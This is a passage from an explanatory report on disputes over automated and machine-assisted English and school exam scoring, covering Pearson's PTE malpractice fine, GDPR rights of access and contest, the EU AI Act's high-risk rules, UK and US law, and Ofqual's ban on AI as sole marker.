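Since *DK and RK*, judges who believe an accused student have had to explain why in some detail. The Court of Appeal's *Amanat Hussain Chowdhury v Secretary Of State for The Home Department* (2025) describes a case in which a First-tier judge found a student credible and allowed his appeal in 2022. The Upper Tribunal set that decision aside in 2023 and ordered a new hearing, because the judge hadn't adequately explained how the student's account overcame the evidence against him.

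### Pearson's fine and the revoked results

Stand-ins also took the online version of PTE Academic, which candidates could sit at home between January 2022 and November 2023. It was never valid for visas. Ofqual's *Pearson* (2025), a penalty notice, says that from May 2023 universities in the UK and Australia increasingly reported students whose English didn't match their scores. Pearson kept the online test running, but in July it restricted bookings and put suspect results on hold.

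Pearson then revoked 9,910 results in bulk. It had checked a sample of the results that met its new security criteria and concluded that it could identify signs of malpractice in 99% of such cases. It revoked or withheld another 2,906 results through its normal monitoring.

In December 2025, Ofqual fined Pearson £750,000, mainly for failing to manage the risk of malpractice, respond quickly and tell the regulator promptly. Ofqual also found that Pearson had revoked some genuine results, and counted this as an aggravating factor.

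The evidence for that finding came from retakes. Pearson offered free new tests to people whose results it had revoked. Of the 276 who took one at a test centre, 11 (4%) got a high score comparable to their online one. The share among all 9,910 was probably lower because honest candidates had more reason to try again, though some of them may never have used the offer.

Pearson had also allowed appeals, but upheld none. By retaking the test under supervision, these candidates could produce new evidence without access to the provider's files. The Home Office didn't allow people with invalid TOEIC results to do this, because it assumed that all of them had used deception.

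## Candidates' rights under data protection and AI law

Students accused of cheating on TOEIC struggled to get their own recordings from ETS, and none of the main English test providers promises in its rules to explain a mark. General law can help with both problems because it gives people rights over their data and over automated decisions, regardless of the exam contract. These rights are strongest in the European Union (EU), weaker in the UK and patchy in the United States.

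The main EU law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Its duties fall mostly on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's data. An exam provider is the controller of its candidates' answers and scores, and a university is the controller of its applicants' files. The GDPR covers organisations based in the EU and those elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU, so it protects someone who takes an American company's test in Madrid. Someone who takes the same test in Hanoi to apply to a university in Dublin may have GDPR rights against the university but not against the test company.

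### Access to answers and marks

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same accounting exam for the fourth time in 2009. He challenged the result unsuccessfully, then asked the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Ireland for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script. Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner considered that exam scripts are not generally personal data and refused to investigate.

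The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) that a candidate's exam answers are the candidate's personal data. The answers show what the candidate knows, the exam body collects them to judge that person, and the result may decide whether he or she enters a profession. The examiner's comments on the answers are also the candidate's personal data. This is true even if the examiner didn't know whose script it was. The case arose under an older law, but the GDPR also gives people a right to a copy of their personal data.

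The reasoning in Nowak, which concerned human examiners, also fits the output of a scoring engine. A mark for fluency, a low-confidence warning or a flag for a suspected template is information about one candidate and can affect that candidate's future. On PTE Academic, where a person and an engine both mark the content of an essay, a candidate who requests this data might learn that the two marks differed and that a second person had to decide.

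The right of access doesn't extend to the exam questions, and giving candidates a copy of their data must not harm other people's rights. A provider that reuses its questions has a reason to resist releasing answers that reveal them.

A controller normally has a month to answer an access request, but Pearson allows only 14 days to request a PTE rescore, so a candidate will usually have to pay for one before seeing the data. IELTS allows six weeks, which is enough only if the candidate requests the data almost immediately.

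A provider can refuse an excessive access request. In March 2026, the CJEU ruled that a request can be excessive if its only purpose is to seek compensation for a breach of the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*. A candidate who wants to check a mark has a different purpose. Arthur Cox's *Brillen Rottler*, a law firm's review of the case, adds that controllers must judge each request on its facts and need clear evidence to refuse one.

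### Correcting data without correcting answers

The GDPR also gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. In Nowak's case, the CJEU ruled that candidates can't use this right to replace wrong answers with right ones, because the script is meant to show what they knew on the day, mistakes included.

The judges gave three examples of inaccuracies: the exam body attributes one candidate's script to another, loses part of a script, or keeps comments that don't accurately record the examiner's assessment. A TOEIC student who heard a stranger's voice on a recording filed under their name would fit the first example.

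The IELTS failure seems closest to the third. Experts had decided which answers earned a mark, and faulty software recorded a zero for some of those answers. The right is much less useful against an engine that scores a style of writing too low. The provider could reply that the stored mark is what the engine produced, so the record is accurate even if the judgement was poor.

The judges also thought that candidates might have a right to have their scripts destroyed after a time. They saw no obvious need to keep a script that identifies the candidate once nobody can challenge the result. Destroying scripts protects privacy, but it could make late corrections impossible. Cambridge English could correct two-year-old IELTS results because it still had the candidates' answers. A provider has a reasonable case for keeping answers to look for scoring faults, provided it sets a time limit and tells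 candidates.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR deals with automated decisions. It applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Such decisions are prohibited unless one of three exceptions applies:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and a controller.
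- EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

Exam providers might argue that they only report scores and that universities make the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), the German credit agency SCHUFA similarly said that its business partners made the decisions. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

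The court held that producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22, because the banks relied on it so heavily that they refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. The court also noted that under a narrower reading, the agency would owe the consumer no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't give one because it generally didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

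Automated exam scores closely resemble SCHUFA's credit scores. A university with a fixed English requirement rejects applicants below it at least as reliably as a bank refuses people with poor credit scores, and its admissions staff know no more about the scoring engine than a bank knows about SCHUFA's formula. SCHUFA's scores predicted behaviour, whereas an exam measures what a person has already done. This difference probably matters little, because the CJEU described "decision" as a broad concept and based its ruling on the effect of the score.

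The condition that processing be solely automated is harder to apply to exams. Duolingo uses no human markers, so its scores are the most likely to meet it. PTE has people mark some content, and TOEFL has people review answers that its engine scores with low confidence, so either test's provider could argue that a person took part. But a candidate may fail because of one section. Software alone marks IELTS Reading, so a university that rejects a candidate for missing its Reading minimum is relying on a fully automated result, even though human examiners marked the candidate's essays.

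A provider whose scores fall under Article 22 needs one of the exceptions. It could argue that automated scoring is necessary for its contract with the candidate, but IELTS uses human examiners, which suggests that a test can do without automated scoring, at least for essays and speech. Consent is also doubtful if every test the university accepts uses automated scoring, because the candidate has no real choice. The GDPR's preamble adds that such decisions shouldn't concern children, which is a problem for school exams and for 17-year-olds applying to university. The preamble helps courts interpret the law but isn't binding by itself.

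Article 22 also requires a provider that relies on contract or consent to offer a way to contest the score. Duolingo describes no way to challenge a certified score, which would be hard to reconcile with this requirement if Article 22 applies. Pearson and ETS come closer to meeting it by offering paid rescores.

Sarra (2020) argues in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that contesting a decision means more than getting a human involved or objecting to the result in general terms. An exam provider could have an employee confirm that a candidate's file was complete and call that human intervention, but the candidate would have had no chance to argue that the essay deserved a higher mark.

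### What an explanation must contain

When Article 22 applies, the candidate can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in a case where an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

According to the CJEU press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could make sense of it. It may help to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result.

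For an essay, an adequate explanation might list the qualities the engine measured, give the candidate's result on each and show how these results produced the score. It might add that the essay would have received 6.5 instead of 6.0 with half as many grammatical errors. A kappa figure or a page about the rubric would not be adequate, because neither shows how the engine used this candidate's essay.

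A provider that uses a feature-based engine can give this explanation, because an expert can trace how the engine reached its marks. A prompted language model's account of its own marks is unreliable. Since the court requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", a provider that uses such a model may be unable to give a truthful one in the detail the law requires.

A provider can't withhold information from a candidate just by calling its engine a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the provider's interests against the candidate's and decides how much to release. The CJEU also ruled that national law can't automatically bar access whenever a trade secret is involved.

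Even a good explanation doesn't by itself show that the mark was wrong. The candidate has a strong case if the engine lowered the score for grammatical errors that aren't there, but if the errors are real, the explanation mainly helps them prepare for a retake.

### A rejected applicant half a band short

Suppose that Marta, who lives in Lisbon, applies to a Dutch university that requires 6.5 on an English test. An engine is the sole marker and gives her 6.0. The university rejects her. Who made the decision depends on how the university uses the score:

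| What the university does | What probably counts as an automated decision |
|---|---|
| Its software rejects everyone below 6.5 | The score and the rejection |
| An officer sees the 6.0 and rejects her, as for everyone below 6.5 | The score, and arguably the rejection |
| An officer also reads her application essay, and often admits people with 6.0 | Neither |

In the first case, Marta can challenge both organisations under Article 22. The university has to explain its rule and have a person consider her objections, and the test provider has to explain the score and let her contest it.

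The second case is closest to SCHUFA because a person technically made the rejection, but the score had already determined it. Marta's main dispute is with the test provider, which has her answers, knows how the engine works and can change the result. She can also argue that the officer's involvement was a formality.

In the third case, the score was one consideration among several, so Article 22 probably doesn't help the candidate against either organisation. She still has the right to see her answers and marks, because that right doesn't depend on how anyone made a decision. She can also use the provider's rescore service and the university's appeal process.

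In all three cases, Marta should request a rescore before the provider's deadline, send the provider an access request the same day, and ask the university to keep her application open. If the provider corrects her score, it normally has to tell the organisations that received the old one. But the GDPR doesn't oblige the university to give her a place that has since gone to someone else.

The law also doesn't help her if the 6.0 resulted from ordinary measurement error. She could argue that the university should allow for such errors near its cut score, but that is an argument about admissions policy, and no data about her is inaccurate.

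Going to court would take too long to save Marta's place. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. Nowak waited more than seven years from his request to the ruling. Such lawsuits can change how providers treat later candidates, but Marta's best chance is that the provider already knows the law and answers her promptly.

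### The UK after the 2025 Act

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the part on automated decisions. The new rules took effect in February 2026. For most automated decisions, an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions, but it must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

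Stricter limits still apply to automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records and biometric data that identifies a person. Exam answers are usually ordinary data, so a UK provider can now use software as the sole marker without having to show that this is necessary or that candidates consented. If the provider used voice matching to accuse someone of impersonation, as ETS did with TOEIC, the stricter limits could apply.

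The 2025 Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". This should prevent a provider from escaping the rules by having someone approve every score without reviewing it. It is less clear whether a score counts as solely automated when a person marks a small part of the test. UK courts may take the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings into account but don't have to follow them, since both came after the UK left the EU.

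UK candidates are worse off than EU candidates when they ask for their scripts. The Data Protection Act 2018 exempts candidates' exam answers from the right of access. The exemption doesn't cover the examiner's comments or the marks, though the exam body can delay its reply if the request arrives before the results. A candidate might therefore learn that their third paragraph was off topic but be unable to reread it. Some exam bodies return scripts under their own rules, but data protection law doesn't require them to.

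### Why exam scoring is high-risk under the EU AI Act

While the GDPR mostly gives rights to individuals, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly puts duties on the companies that build and use AI systems. The heaviest duties apply to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Its closed list of high-risk uses includes four in education: deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education a person can access, and detecting prohibited behaviour by students in tests. These uses are listed because a faulty system can alter someone's education and career, and can repeat old patterns of discrimination on a large scale.

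An engine that scores school exams or university coursework clearly evaluates learning outcomes. An English test for admission also fits the list well, because universities use it to decide who gets in. Professional licensing exams fit less clearly, since many candidates have already finished their education. The fourth use could cover software that monitors candidates during a test, and perhaps also Pearson's template detector.

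The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies a system by what it is for, so providers can't avoid the high-risk classification by adding human markers. The guidelines also treat linked components as one system when their combined output influences a decision about a person, so a speech recogniser and the scoring engine that uses its transcript would count together. The guidelines are still a draft, and the final version won't bind the courts.

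There is an exemption for systems that do minor or preparatory work. *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen*, a summary of the draft guidelines by the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, gives the example of software that sorts applications by level of education without judging anyone's suitability. An engine that only checks human marks for inconsistencies might also qualify. But the exemption doesn't cover profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, and a scoring engine arguably does that.

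The AI Act covers only AI systems, which generally excludes software that follows rules written entirely by people. The program that compared IELTS answers with a key is probably excluded for this reason. If so, the Act did not apply to the largest recent scoring failure, although the GDPR applies to any automated processing.

### What providers and deployers must do

The AI Act calls the company that develops a system its provider, and an organisation that uses the system its deployer. A test company that builds its own engine and scores exams with it is both. The Act can also apply to companies outside the EU if the results are used there, so American and British test companies that supply scores to EU universities have reason to prepare. The duties most relevant to a disputed score are:

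| Duty | Who has it | How it could help a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Check training data for bias and reduce it | Provider | May reveal that the engine marks a group too low |
| Test accuracy and document the system | Provider | Gives a regulator something to inspect |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months | Both | May show what happened to one answer |
| Arrange human oversight | Both | Someone must be able to override the engine |
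| Tell people that a high-risk system helps decide about them | Deployer | The candidate knows there is an engine to ask about |

These duties mostly help candidates indirectly, because authorities can demand the technical documents but candidates can't. Six months of logs would also not have fully covered a fault like the one in IELTS, which lasted for two years.

Checking for bias often requires sensitive information, such as candidates' ethnic origin or disabilities, which the GDPR restricts. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, allows companies to use such data to check for bias when other data isn't adequate, as long as they protect it and delete it afterwards. This makes it harder for providers to justify not knowing how their scoring engines treat disabled candidates.

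### The right to an explanation and its limits

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If they ask, the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

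An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, discusses what Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation. For exams, the main addition is that Article 86 isn't limited to decisions made solely by machine. If a person and an automated system both marked a candidate's essay, the candidate could ask what the system contributed, even if Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply.

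Article 86 gives a right to an explanation, but not to a new mark or a human reviewer. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and EU or national law can make exceptions. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That standard is sensible, but Article 86 requires only that explanations be "clear and meaningful".

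Article 86 also has a gap much like the one the CJEU closed in the SCHUFA case, because it covers only decisions taken by the deployer of an AI system. In Marta's case, the test company runs the engine, while the university rejects her without using any AI itself. The company could argue that it made no decision, and the university could argue that it deployed no system. A court could close the gap by treating the score as a decision, as the CJEU did under the GDPR, but Article 86 does not settle the point.

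### When the AI Act's rules apply

The duties for high-risk systems in education were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates that matter for exams are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act in general, including, on its face, Article 86 |
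| 2 December 2027 | Classification rules and duties for high-risk systems in education |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The omnibus postponed three sections of the Act, none of which contains Article 86. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that obligations the omnibus doesn't address keep their original dates. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A candidate could cite the article now, but a provider would have a serious argument that no scoring engine is covered yet.

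Existing engines may also be exempt for a long time. For a system on the market before 2 December 2027, the AI Act applies to its provider and deployers only if its design changes significantly after that date. The European Parliament and Council extend this exemption to further copies of the same model. A private test company could therefore keep using an old engine for years without taking on the new duties. Because the exemption covers the whole Act, candidates might also have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

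It isn't clear what counts as a significant change to a scoring engine. Replacing a feature-based engine with a language model would almost certainly count, but retraining an existing engine on this year's essays might not, even though it could change many candidates' marks. The exemption gives companies a reason to describe their updates as minor and to put off improvements that would bring the engine under the Act.

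The European Commission's final guidelines could clarify some of this. The Commission extended the consultation on the draft to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

### The United States

The United States has no general right to contest an automated decision. The federal Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets students or their parents inspect the education records that a school holds and ask it to correct inaccuracies. Like the right to correction in Nowak's case, this covers a wrongly recorded mark but not one that the student considers too harsh. The act applies to schools and agencies that receive federal education money, so it is of little use against a private English test company. The Texas districts that sued over computer scoring relied on limits to the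 education commissioner's powers, not on any right of students to challenge a computer's mark.

Some states have started to pass their own laws. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI law that covered decisions about access to education. When an AI system contributed substantially to a decision against someone, the original text required the organisation to give its main reasons, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it. Lawmakers began revising the law before it took effect, and in August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026. The rights a candidate can rely on therefore depend on which version is in force.

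From January 2027, regulations under California's consumer privacy law require businesses to give notice and information when they use technology to replace, or largely replace, human judgement in significant decisions, including admission to academic programmes and the award of educational credentials. In some cases, people can also opt out or appeal to a human. The law covers only for-profit businesses above a certain size, so it excludes public universities and non-profit test providers such as ETS.

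Neither Colorado's original law nor California's regulations list professional licensing exams. A candidate would have to argue that a licence is an employment opportunity or, in Colorado, an essential government service. Both sets of rules also focus on whoever makes the decision, so an applicant rejected over a test score could face the same problem as Marta, with no ruling like SCHUFA to rely on.

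## Exam regulation, audit and disclosure

Data protection law mostly helps candidates after an automated system has scored them. An exam regulator can act earlier by deciding who or what may award marks. In England, Ofqual does not allow AI to be the sole marker in any qualification it regulates. The United States has no equivalent regulator, and candidates there depend more on disclosure laws and professional standards.

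### Why England requires a human marker

Ofqual told exam bodies in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker would break its existing rules (Ofqual, 2024). This is partly because *Section J*, which defines the terms in Ofqual's rulebook, describes an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Ofqual's *Online standardisation of assessors* adds that assessors must understand the marking criteria and apply them accurately and consistently. Software may be consistent, but it doesn't meet the definition of an assessor because it isn't a person. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, from the exam body Gateway Qualifications, explains that the ban also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves. A college tutor therefore can't submit a chatbot's marks for assignments without reviewing them.

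Ofqual could rewrite the definition, so its other reasons matter more in the long run. It takes a precautionary approach because AI marking might be biased, inaccurate or impossible to explain, and because people's education and jobs depend on about 11 million certificates a year. It also accepts that more evidence could change its view.

Marking against a fixed key is allowed because Ofqual doesn't count it as AI. Ofqual uses a UK government definition under which AI is "adaptive", meaning it can go beyond the purpose it was designed for, and "autonomous", meaning it can make decisions without a human. A program that can only apply marking rules set by human experts is neither. The computer repeats a judgement the experts have already made, such as that "oxygen" earns the mark.

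This distinction works well for answer keys but less well for a feature-based engine whose weights no longer change. Such an engine isn't obviously adaptive, but a statistical procedure, not an expert, set its weights. The definition of an assessor probably rules it out as a sole marker anyway.

The distinction is also a poor indicator of risk. The software that gave 63,216 IELTS tests a wrong result only compared answers with a key. The general requirements in Ofqual's *Section D* still apply to key-based marking. Every qualification must be as valid, reliable and free of bias as possible, and Ofqual was able to fine Cambridge English for the failure.

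### Whether the rule covers PTE Academic

Ofqual regulates PTE Academic and fined Pearson over cheating on the test's online version. It is unclear how the ban on sole marking by machine applies to the test's scoring. People mark some of the content, but an engine alone marks pronunciation and oral fluency.

Ofqual's wording doesn't settle whether the ban applies to the whole test, each answer or each quality being marked. The 2024 policy refers to a sole marker of "students' work", and Williamson refers to the sole way of determining "a student's mark". If the ban applies to the whole test, PTE complies, because people contribute to the result. If it applies to each answer, PTE breaks it wherever only a trained engine marks a spoken answer. If it applies to each quality, the scoring of pronunciation breaks it even where a person marks the content.

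Williamson also writes that using AI as a "sole or primary marker" would not comply. This standard is stricter, since the engine scores every PTE answer and could fairly be called the primary marker. But her paper is mainly about school exams and vocational qualifications in England, and as a working paper it doesn't change the rules. In August 2025, Pearson began using human markers for more content, which brought PTE closer to compliance however the rules are read.

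A candidate who thinks the engine misjudged their accent could ask Ofqual how it interprets the ban. The answer would matter to other providers too, because under the loosest interpretation a company could comply by having a person mark one short task. Universities in England can also accept tests that Ofqual doesn't regulate, and the ban doesn't apply to those.

### The evidence Ofqual wants

In her January 2026 paper, Williamson concludes that there is no general case for the validity of AI marking in high-stakes qualifications. A provider needs evidence about its own exam, including its candidates, its question types and the abilities it is meant to measure. This demand is reasonable because the same language models' accuracy varied so much between universities in the OpRaise study.

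She doesn't think agreement with human marks is enough either. What that agreement shows depends on whether the engine is meant to predict human marks, reproduce them with their flaws, complement them or improve on them. A developer who claims that an engine improves on human markers, for example, needs other evidence.

Each exam needs its own evidence, which favours tests that use similar tasks every year because the provider can spread the cost of a study over many sittings. That cost is much easier to justify for an English test with a million similar essays a year than for an A level in philosophy with new questions every summer. Williamson also wants providers to consider how the exam may change over time. If people mark less, fewer of them will know how to mark well, and exam boards may start to prefer questions that software can handle.

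Most school exams in England are still handwritten, which is another obstacle. In January 2026, Ofqual was consulting on a few on-screen GCSEs and A levels. Sir Ian Bauckham, the chief regulator, told MPs that students would probably not sit the first of them until about 2030, and that the proposals excluded every subject with more than 100,000 entries.

### The July 2026 update and the case for moving faster

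On 16 July 2026, Ofqual revised its policy on regulating the use of artificial intelligence (Ofqual, 2024). The new summary puts more weight on efficiency, productivity and economic growth, and adds the Business and Trade Secretary to the ministers who had asked for the document. The five objectives are still fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation. In its announcement, which appears in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* from BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children, Ofqual states that "our regulatory approach remains the same". The ban on using AI as the sole marker therefore appears to stand.

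Companies that sell assessment software have still taken Ofqual's update as encouragement. *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* announces that RM is adding AI marking to its platform alongside human markers. RM also notes that some countries want to move faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow.

The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* makes the fullest case for faster adoption. The association, whose members include exam bodies and technology companies, argues that nobody should expect AI to be perfect when human markers get tired and drift from the standard. Exam bodies already use double marking and statistical checks for this reason. The association says they should ask whether AI makes the whole process more accurate and fair, and treat human oversight as part of using AI responsibly instead of a reason to avoid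 it.

That is the right comparison, but the association's main example doesn't show that AI does well in it. In one project, AI marks agreed with benchmark marks on more than 91% of tens of thousands of answers, and people reviewed those the software marked with low confidence. The association doesn't name the exam, describe the questions or say how often two human markers would have agreed. These details matter because 91% agreement would be poor for yes-or-no medical answers but remarkably high for essays marked out of 20. It is also unclear whether the figure includes the answers that people reviewed. If it doesn't, it measures agreement only on the answers that were easier to mark.

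The example supports the kind of hybrid scoring that Ofqual already permits. The association and Ofqual may disagree less about the rules than about how quickly exam bodies should adopt what the rules allow.

### Reviews of GCSE and A-level marking

Most pupils in England take GCSEs at 16, and A levels are the main route to university at 18. Human examiners mark both. Their review process gives candidates several things that the English-language test providers don't.

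Students normally have to request a review of marking through their school, according to Ofqual's *Background information for reviews of marking and moderation* (2025). If the school refuses, it must give them a way to appeal. Exam boards must make marked GCSE scripts available before the deadline for requesting a review, so a school can look for errors before deciding whether to risk paying a fee. In 2025, the ordinary deadline was 25 September, and the boards aimed to reply within 20 days. An A-level student whose university place depended on the result could get a priority review in 15 days, but the school had to apply by 21 August, a week after results came out.

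The reviewer looks for a "marking error" and does not mark the paper afresh. Ofqual's *GCSE (9 to 1) qualification level conditions and requirements* defines a marking error as a mark that "could not reasonably have been awarded". On a question with only right and wrong answers, the reviewer corrects any wrong mark. Where marking requires judgement, Ofqual's *Guidance on considering marking errors on a review or appeal* (2016) tells reviewers to correct only plain errors and unreasonable judgements.

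Suppose an examiner gives an essay 7 out of 12 and the reviewer would have given it 8. Under the English rule, the 7 stands if both marks are reasonable, but the reviewer corrects it if the examiner made an error, such as missing the last page. An IELTS re-mark would give the candidate a fresh judgement from someone who hadn't seen the original mark. The English rule stops students from gaining by getting a more generous marker the second time, but it also means that a student whose first marker was the harsher of the two keeps the lower mark.

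Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) gives the results for summer 2025. AS levels are smaller qualifications than A levels, and some students take them at 17. Schools request a review of each paper or piece of coursework separately, so the last three rows count individual marks, not whole grades.

| | GCSE | AS and A level |
|---|---|---|
| Grades awarded | 5,661,970 | 864,810 |
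| Grades challenged | 243,150 (4.3%) | 58,830 (6.8%) |
| Grades changed | 58,725 (1.0%) | 14,150 (1.6%) |
| Reviewed marks that rose | 26% | 30% |
| Reviewed marks that stayed the same | 63% | 56% |
| Reviewed marks that fell | 11% | 14% |

Nearly a quarter of challenges changed the grade, and 5.2% of GCSE students had at least one grade changed. Many marks fell, but fewer than one in a thousand challenged grades did, probably because schools mostly challenge marks just below a grade boundary, where losing a mark or two doesn't change the grade. A quarter of the GCSE grades they challenged were grade 3s, one below the grade 4 that many colleges and employers require.

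Exam boards charge for a review if the grade stays the same. Since reviewers changed 39% of marks but only 24% of grades, some schools must have paid for reviews that found an error.

Ofqual's figures are much more useful than those from Texas because they include marks that were lowered. About 69% of the changes were increases, but this doesn't prove that examiners were too harsh, because schools choose which papers to send for review, as they do in Texas.

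Sherwood (2025), in *What Ofqual’s new exam data reveals about grading errors*, asks how many errors remain in the 97% of marks that nobody reviewed. About 1.1% of all marks would have been wrong if there were none, and 39% if unreviewed marks were wrong as often as reviewed ones. The true figure is certainly well below 39%, because schools look for marks that seem likely to change, but reviews can't narrow it down much further. More than two-fifths of the changes made on review were of a single mark.

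The figures can still help identify which papers need a closer look. In one AQA GCSE economics paper, reviewers changed 76% of the marks they examined, or 5.9% of all entries. In AQA's main English language paper, they changed only 17%, or 1.2% of all entries. Similar figures for each question on an automated test would help a provider or regulator find faults.

A school that is still dissatisfied can appeal to the exam board. The people who decide the appeal must include someone unconnected with the board, and the board must give its reasons. Ofqual's rules allow appeals on the ground that a marking error remains, but a transitional clause limits appeals to procedural failures until Ofqual gives notice. While that clause applies, a school cannot appeal against bad marking if the marker followed every procedure. After the appeal, Ofqual offers a final review of the board's procedures.

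### Appeals if an engine gave the first mark

Bauckham gave evidence on AI marking to MPs two days before Ofqual's paper was due. In the transcript, the Education Committee's *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation* (2026), he raises two objections besides the fact that AI still makes mistakes. He said students should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, which is difficult if the marking happened inside a "black box". They should also be able to have a different person look at their work, which he thought would become "quite complex and difficult" if AI had given the first mark. He asked whether a person overruling the AI on one paper would mean that all its other marks were wrong too, even those of students who hadn't asked for a review.

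His first objection applies more to the original mark than to the review. A person who reviews an essay can give reasons for the correct mark without knowing how the engine produced the wrong one. The student would get a usable answer but no explanation of the error.

Exam boards already have a duty that partly addresses errors affecting other candidates. If a GCSE review reveals a failure in the assessment process, Ofqual requires the board to take all reasonable steps to find everyone affected, correct or reduce the harm, and prevent a repeat. With human markers, the board can often start by checking one examiner's papers, but an automated scoring engine may have marked every paper in the country.

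A single overturned mark doesn't prove that the engine is faulty or that an examiner is incompetent, so the board would have to look for a pattern, for example by having people re-mark a few hundred similar answers. This would cost money and might delay results, but it would help students who never complained. Bauckham's objection is therefore a good reason to plan for such searches before using an engine, but a weaker reason to think that AI marks can't be challenged fairly.

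The definition of a marking error would also need attention, because it depends partly on whether an assessor used "academic judgment" unreasonably, and the rules assume that assessors are people. A reviewer could still ask whether anyone could reasonably have given the mark.

An examiner who marked a question may not review its marking, so running the same engine again would presumably not count as a review. Pearson admitted breaking this rule with human examiners in 46,797 reviews between 2016 and 2019, according to Ofqual's *Pearson’s Undertaking and Action Plan regarding reviews of marking arrangements* (2022).

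### New York's disclosure law

In 1979, New York passed a law on admissions tests, often called the Truth in Testing law. It covers tests that people pay to take in the state and that colleges or professional schools use to select students, so it excludes licensing exams. As passed, it requires publishers to do three main things:

- File their studies and statistical reports about the test with the state's education commissioner.
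- File the questions that counted, the accepted answers and the rules for turning raw scores into reported ones, soon after the results come out.
- Give candidates who ask the questions, their own answers and the correct answers.

For a multiple-choice test, this is enough for a student to recalculate their score. A student whose answer sheet the scanner misread could find the error without relying on the publisher's check.

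Disclosure is much less useful for an essay, which has no list of accepted answers. The publisher must disclose how it converts a raw score into a reported one, but a scoring engine produces the raw score, so the law doesn't clearly cover the engine's features or weights. The duty to file studies is more promising, because a publisher's comparison of machine and human marks would seem to be a study about the test. Candidates and researchers might therefore get evidence about the engine even if they can't see how it works.

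Test publishers resisted New York's disclosure law mainly because they reuse questions. The Association of American Medical Colleges, which runs the medical school admission test, argued in court that forced disclosure violated its copyright. A federal judge agreed in 1990, but an appeals court sent the case back in 1991 because the facts were in dispute. New York later relaxed the duty to disclose questions for some tests.

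### Professional standards

The main American reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, last published in 2014 by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). Under the standard on automated scoring of complex answers, developers should document what answers at each score level look like and give the theory and evidence behind the scoring method. The accompanying comment calls for research before the engine is used, including checks of its agreement with human markers and evidence that it isn't biased against some groups.

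Under another standard, a testing organisation that finds a material error in a score should send the correction as soon as practicable to everyone known to have received the wrong score. A candidate whose university has the wrong score could cite the standard in a complaint.

The International Test Commission (ITC) and the Association of Test Publishers (ATP) published guidelines on technology-based assessment in 2022. These guidelines are more recent and cover automated scoring of constructed responses in more detail. Williamson presents them, along with ETS's guidance, as a possible basis for judging a scoring engine.

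The bodies that publish these standards don't inspect tests or punish anyone for ignoring the standards, which have force only when someone else adopts them. The US Department of Education draws on the AERA, APA and NCME Standards when outside experts review states' school tests, and expert witnesses use them in lawsuits. A state such as Texas therefore has to defend its testing programme to others, whereas a private company that sells an English test for university admission may never have to.

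Ofqual has much stronger powers. It can fine an exam body or, in the worst case, withdraw its recognition, which would end public funding for its qualifications in England. Ofqual took 26 enforcement actions in 2025, but it hasn't always acted quickly. Bauckham told the Education Committee that he had inherited a backlog of cases, partly because Ofqual did little enforcement during the pandemic.

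### Who can audit a scoring engine

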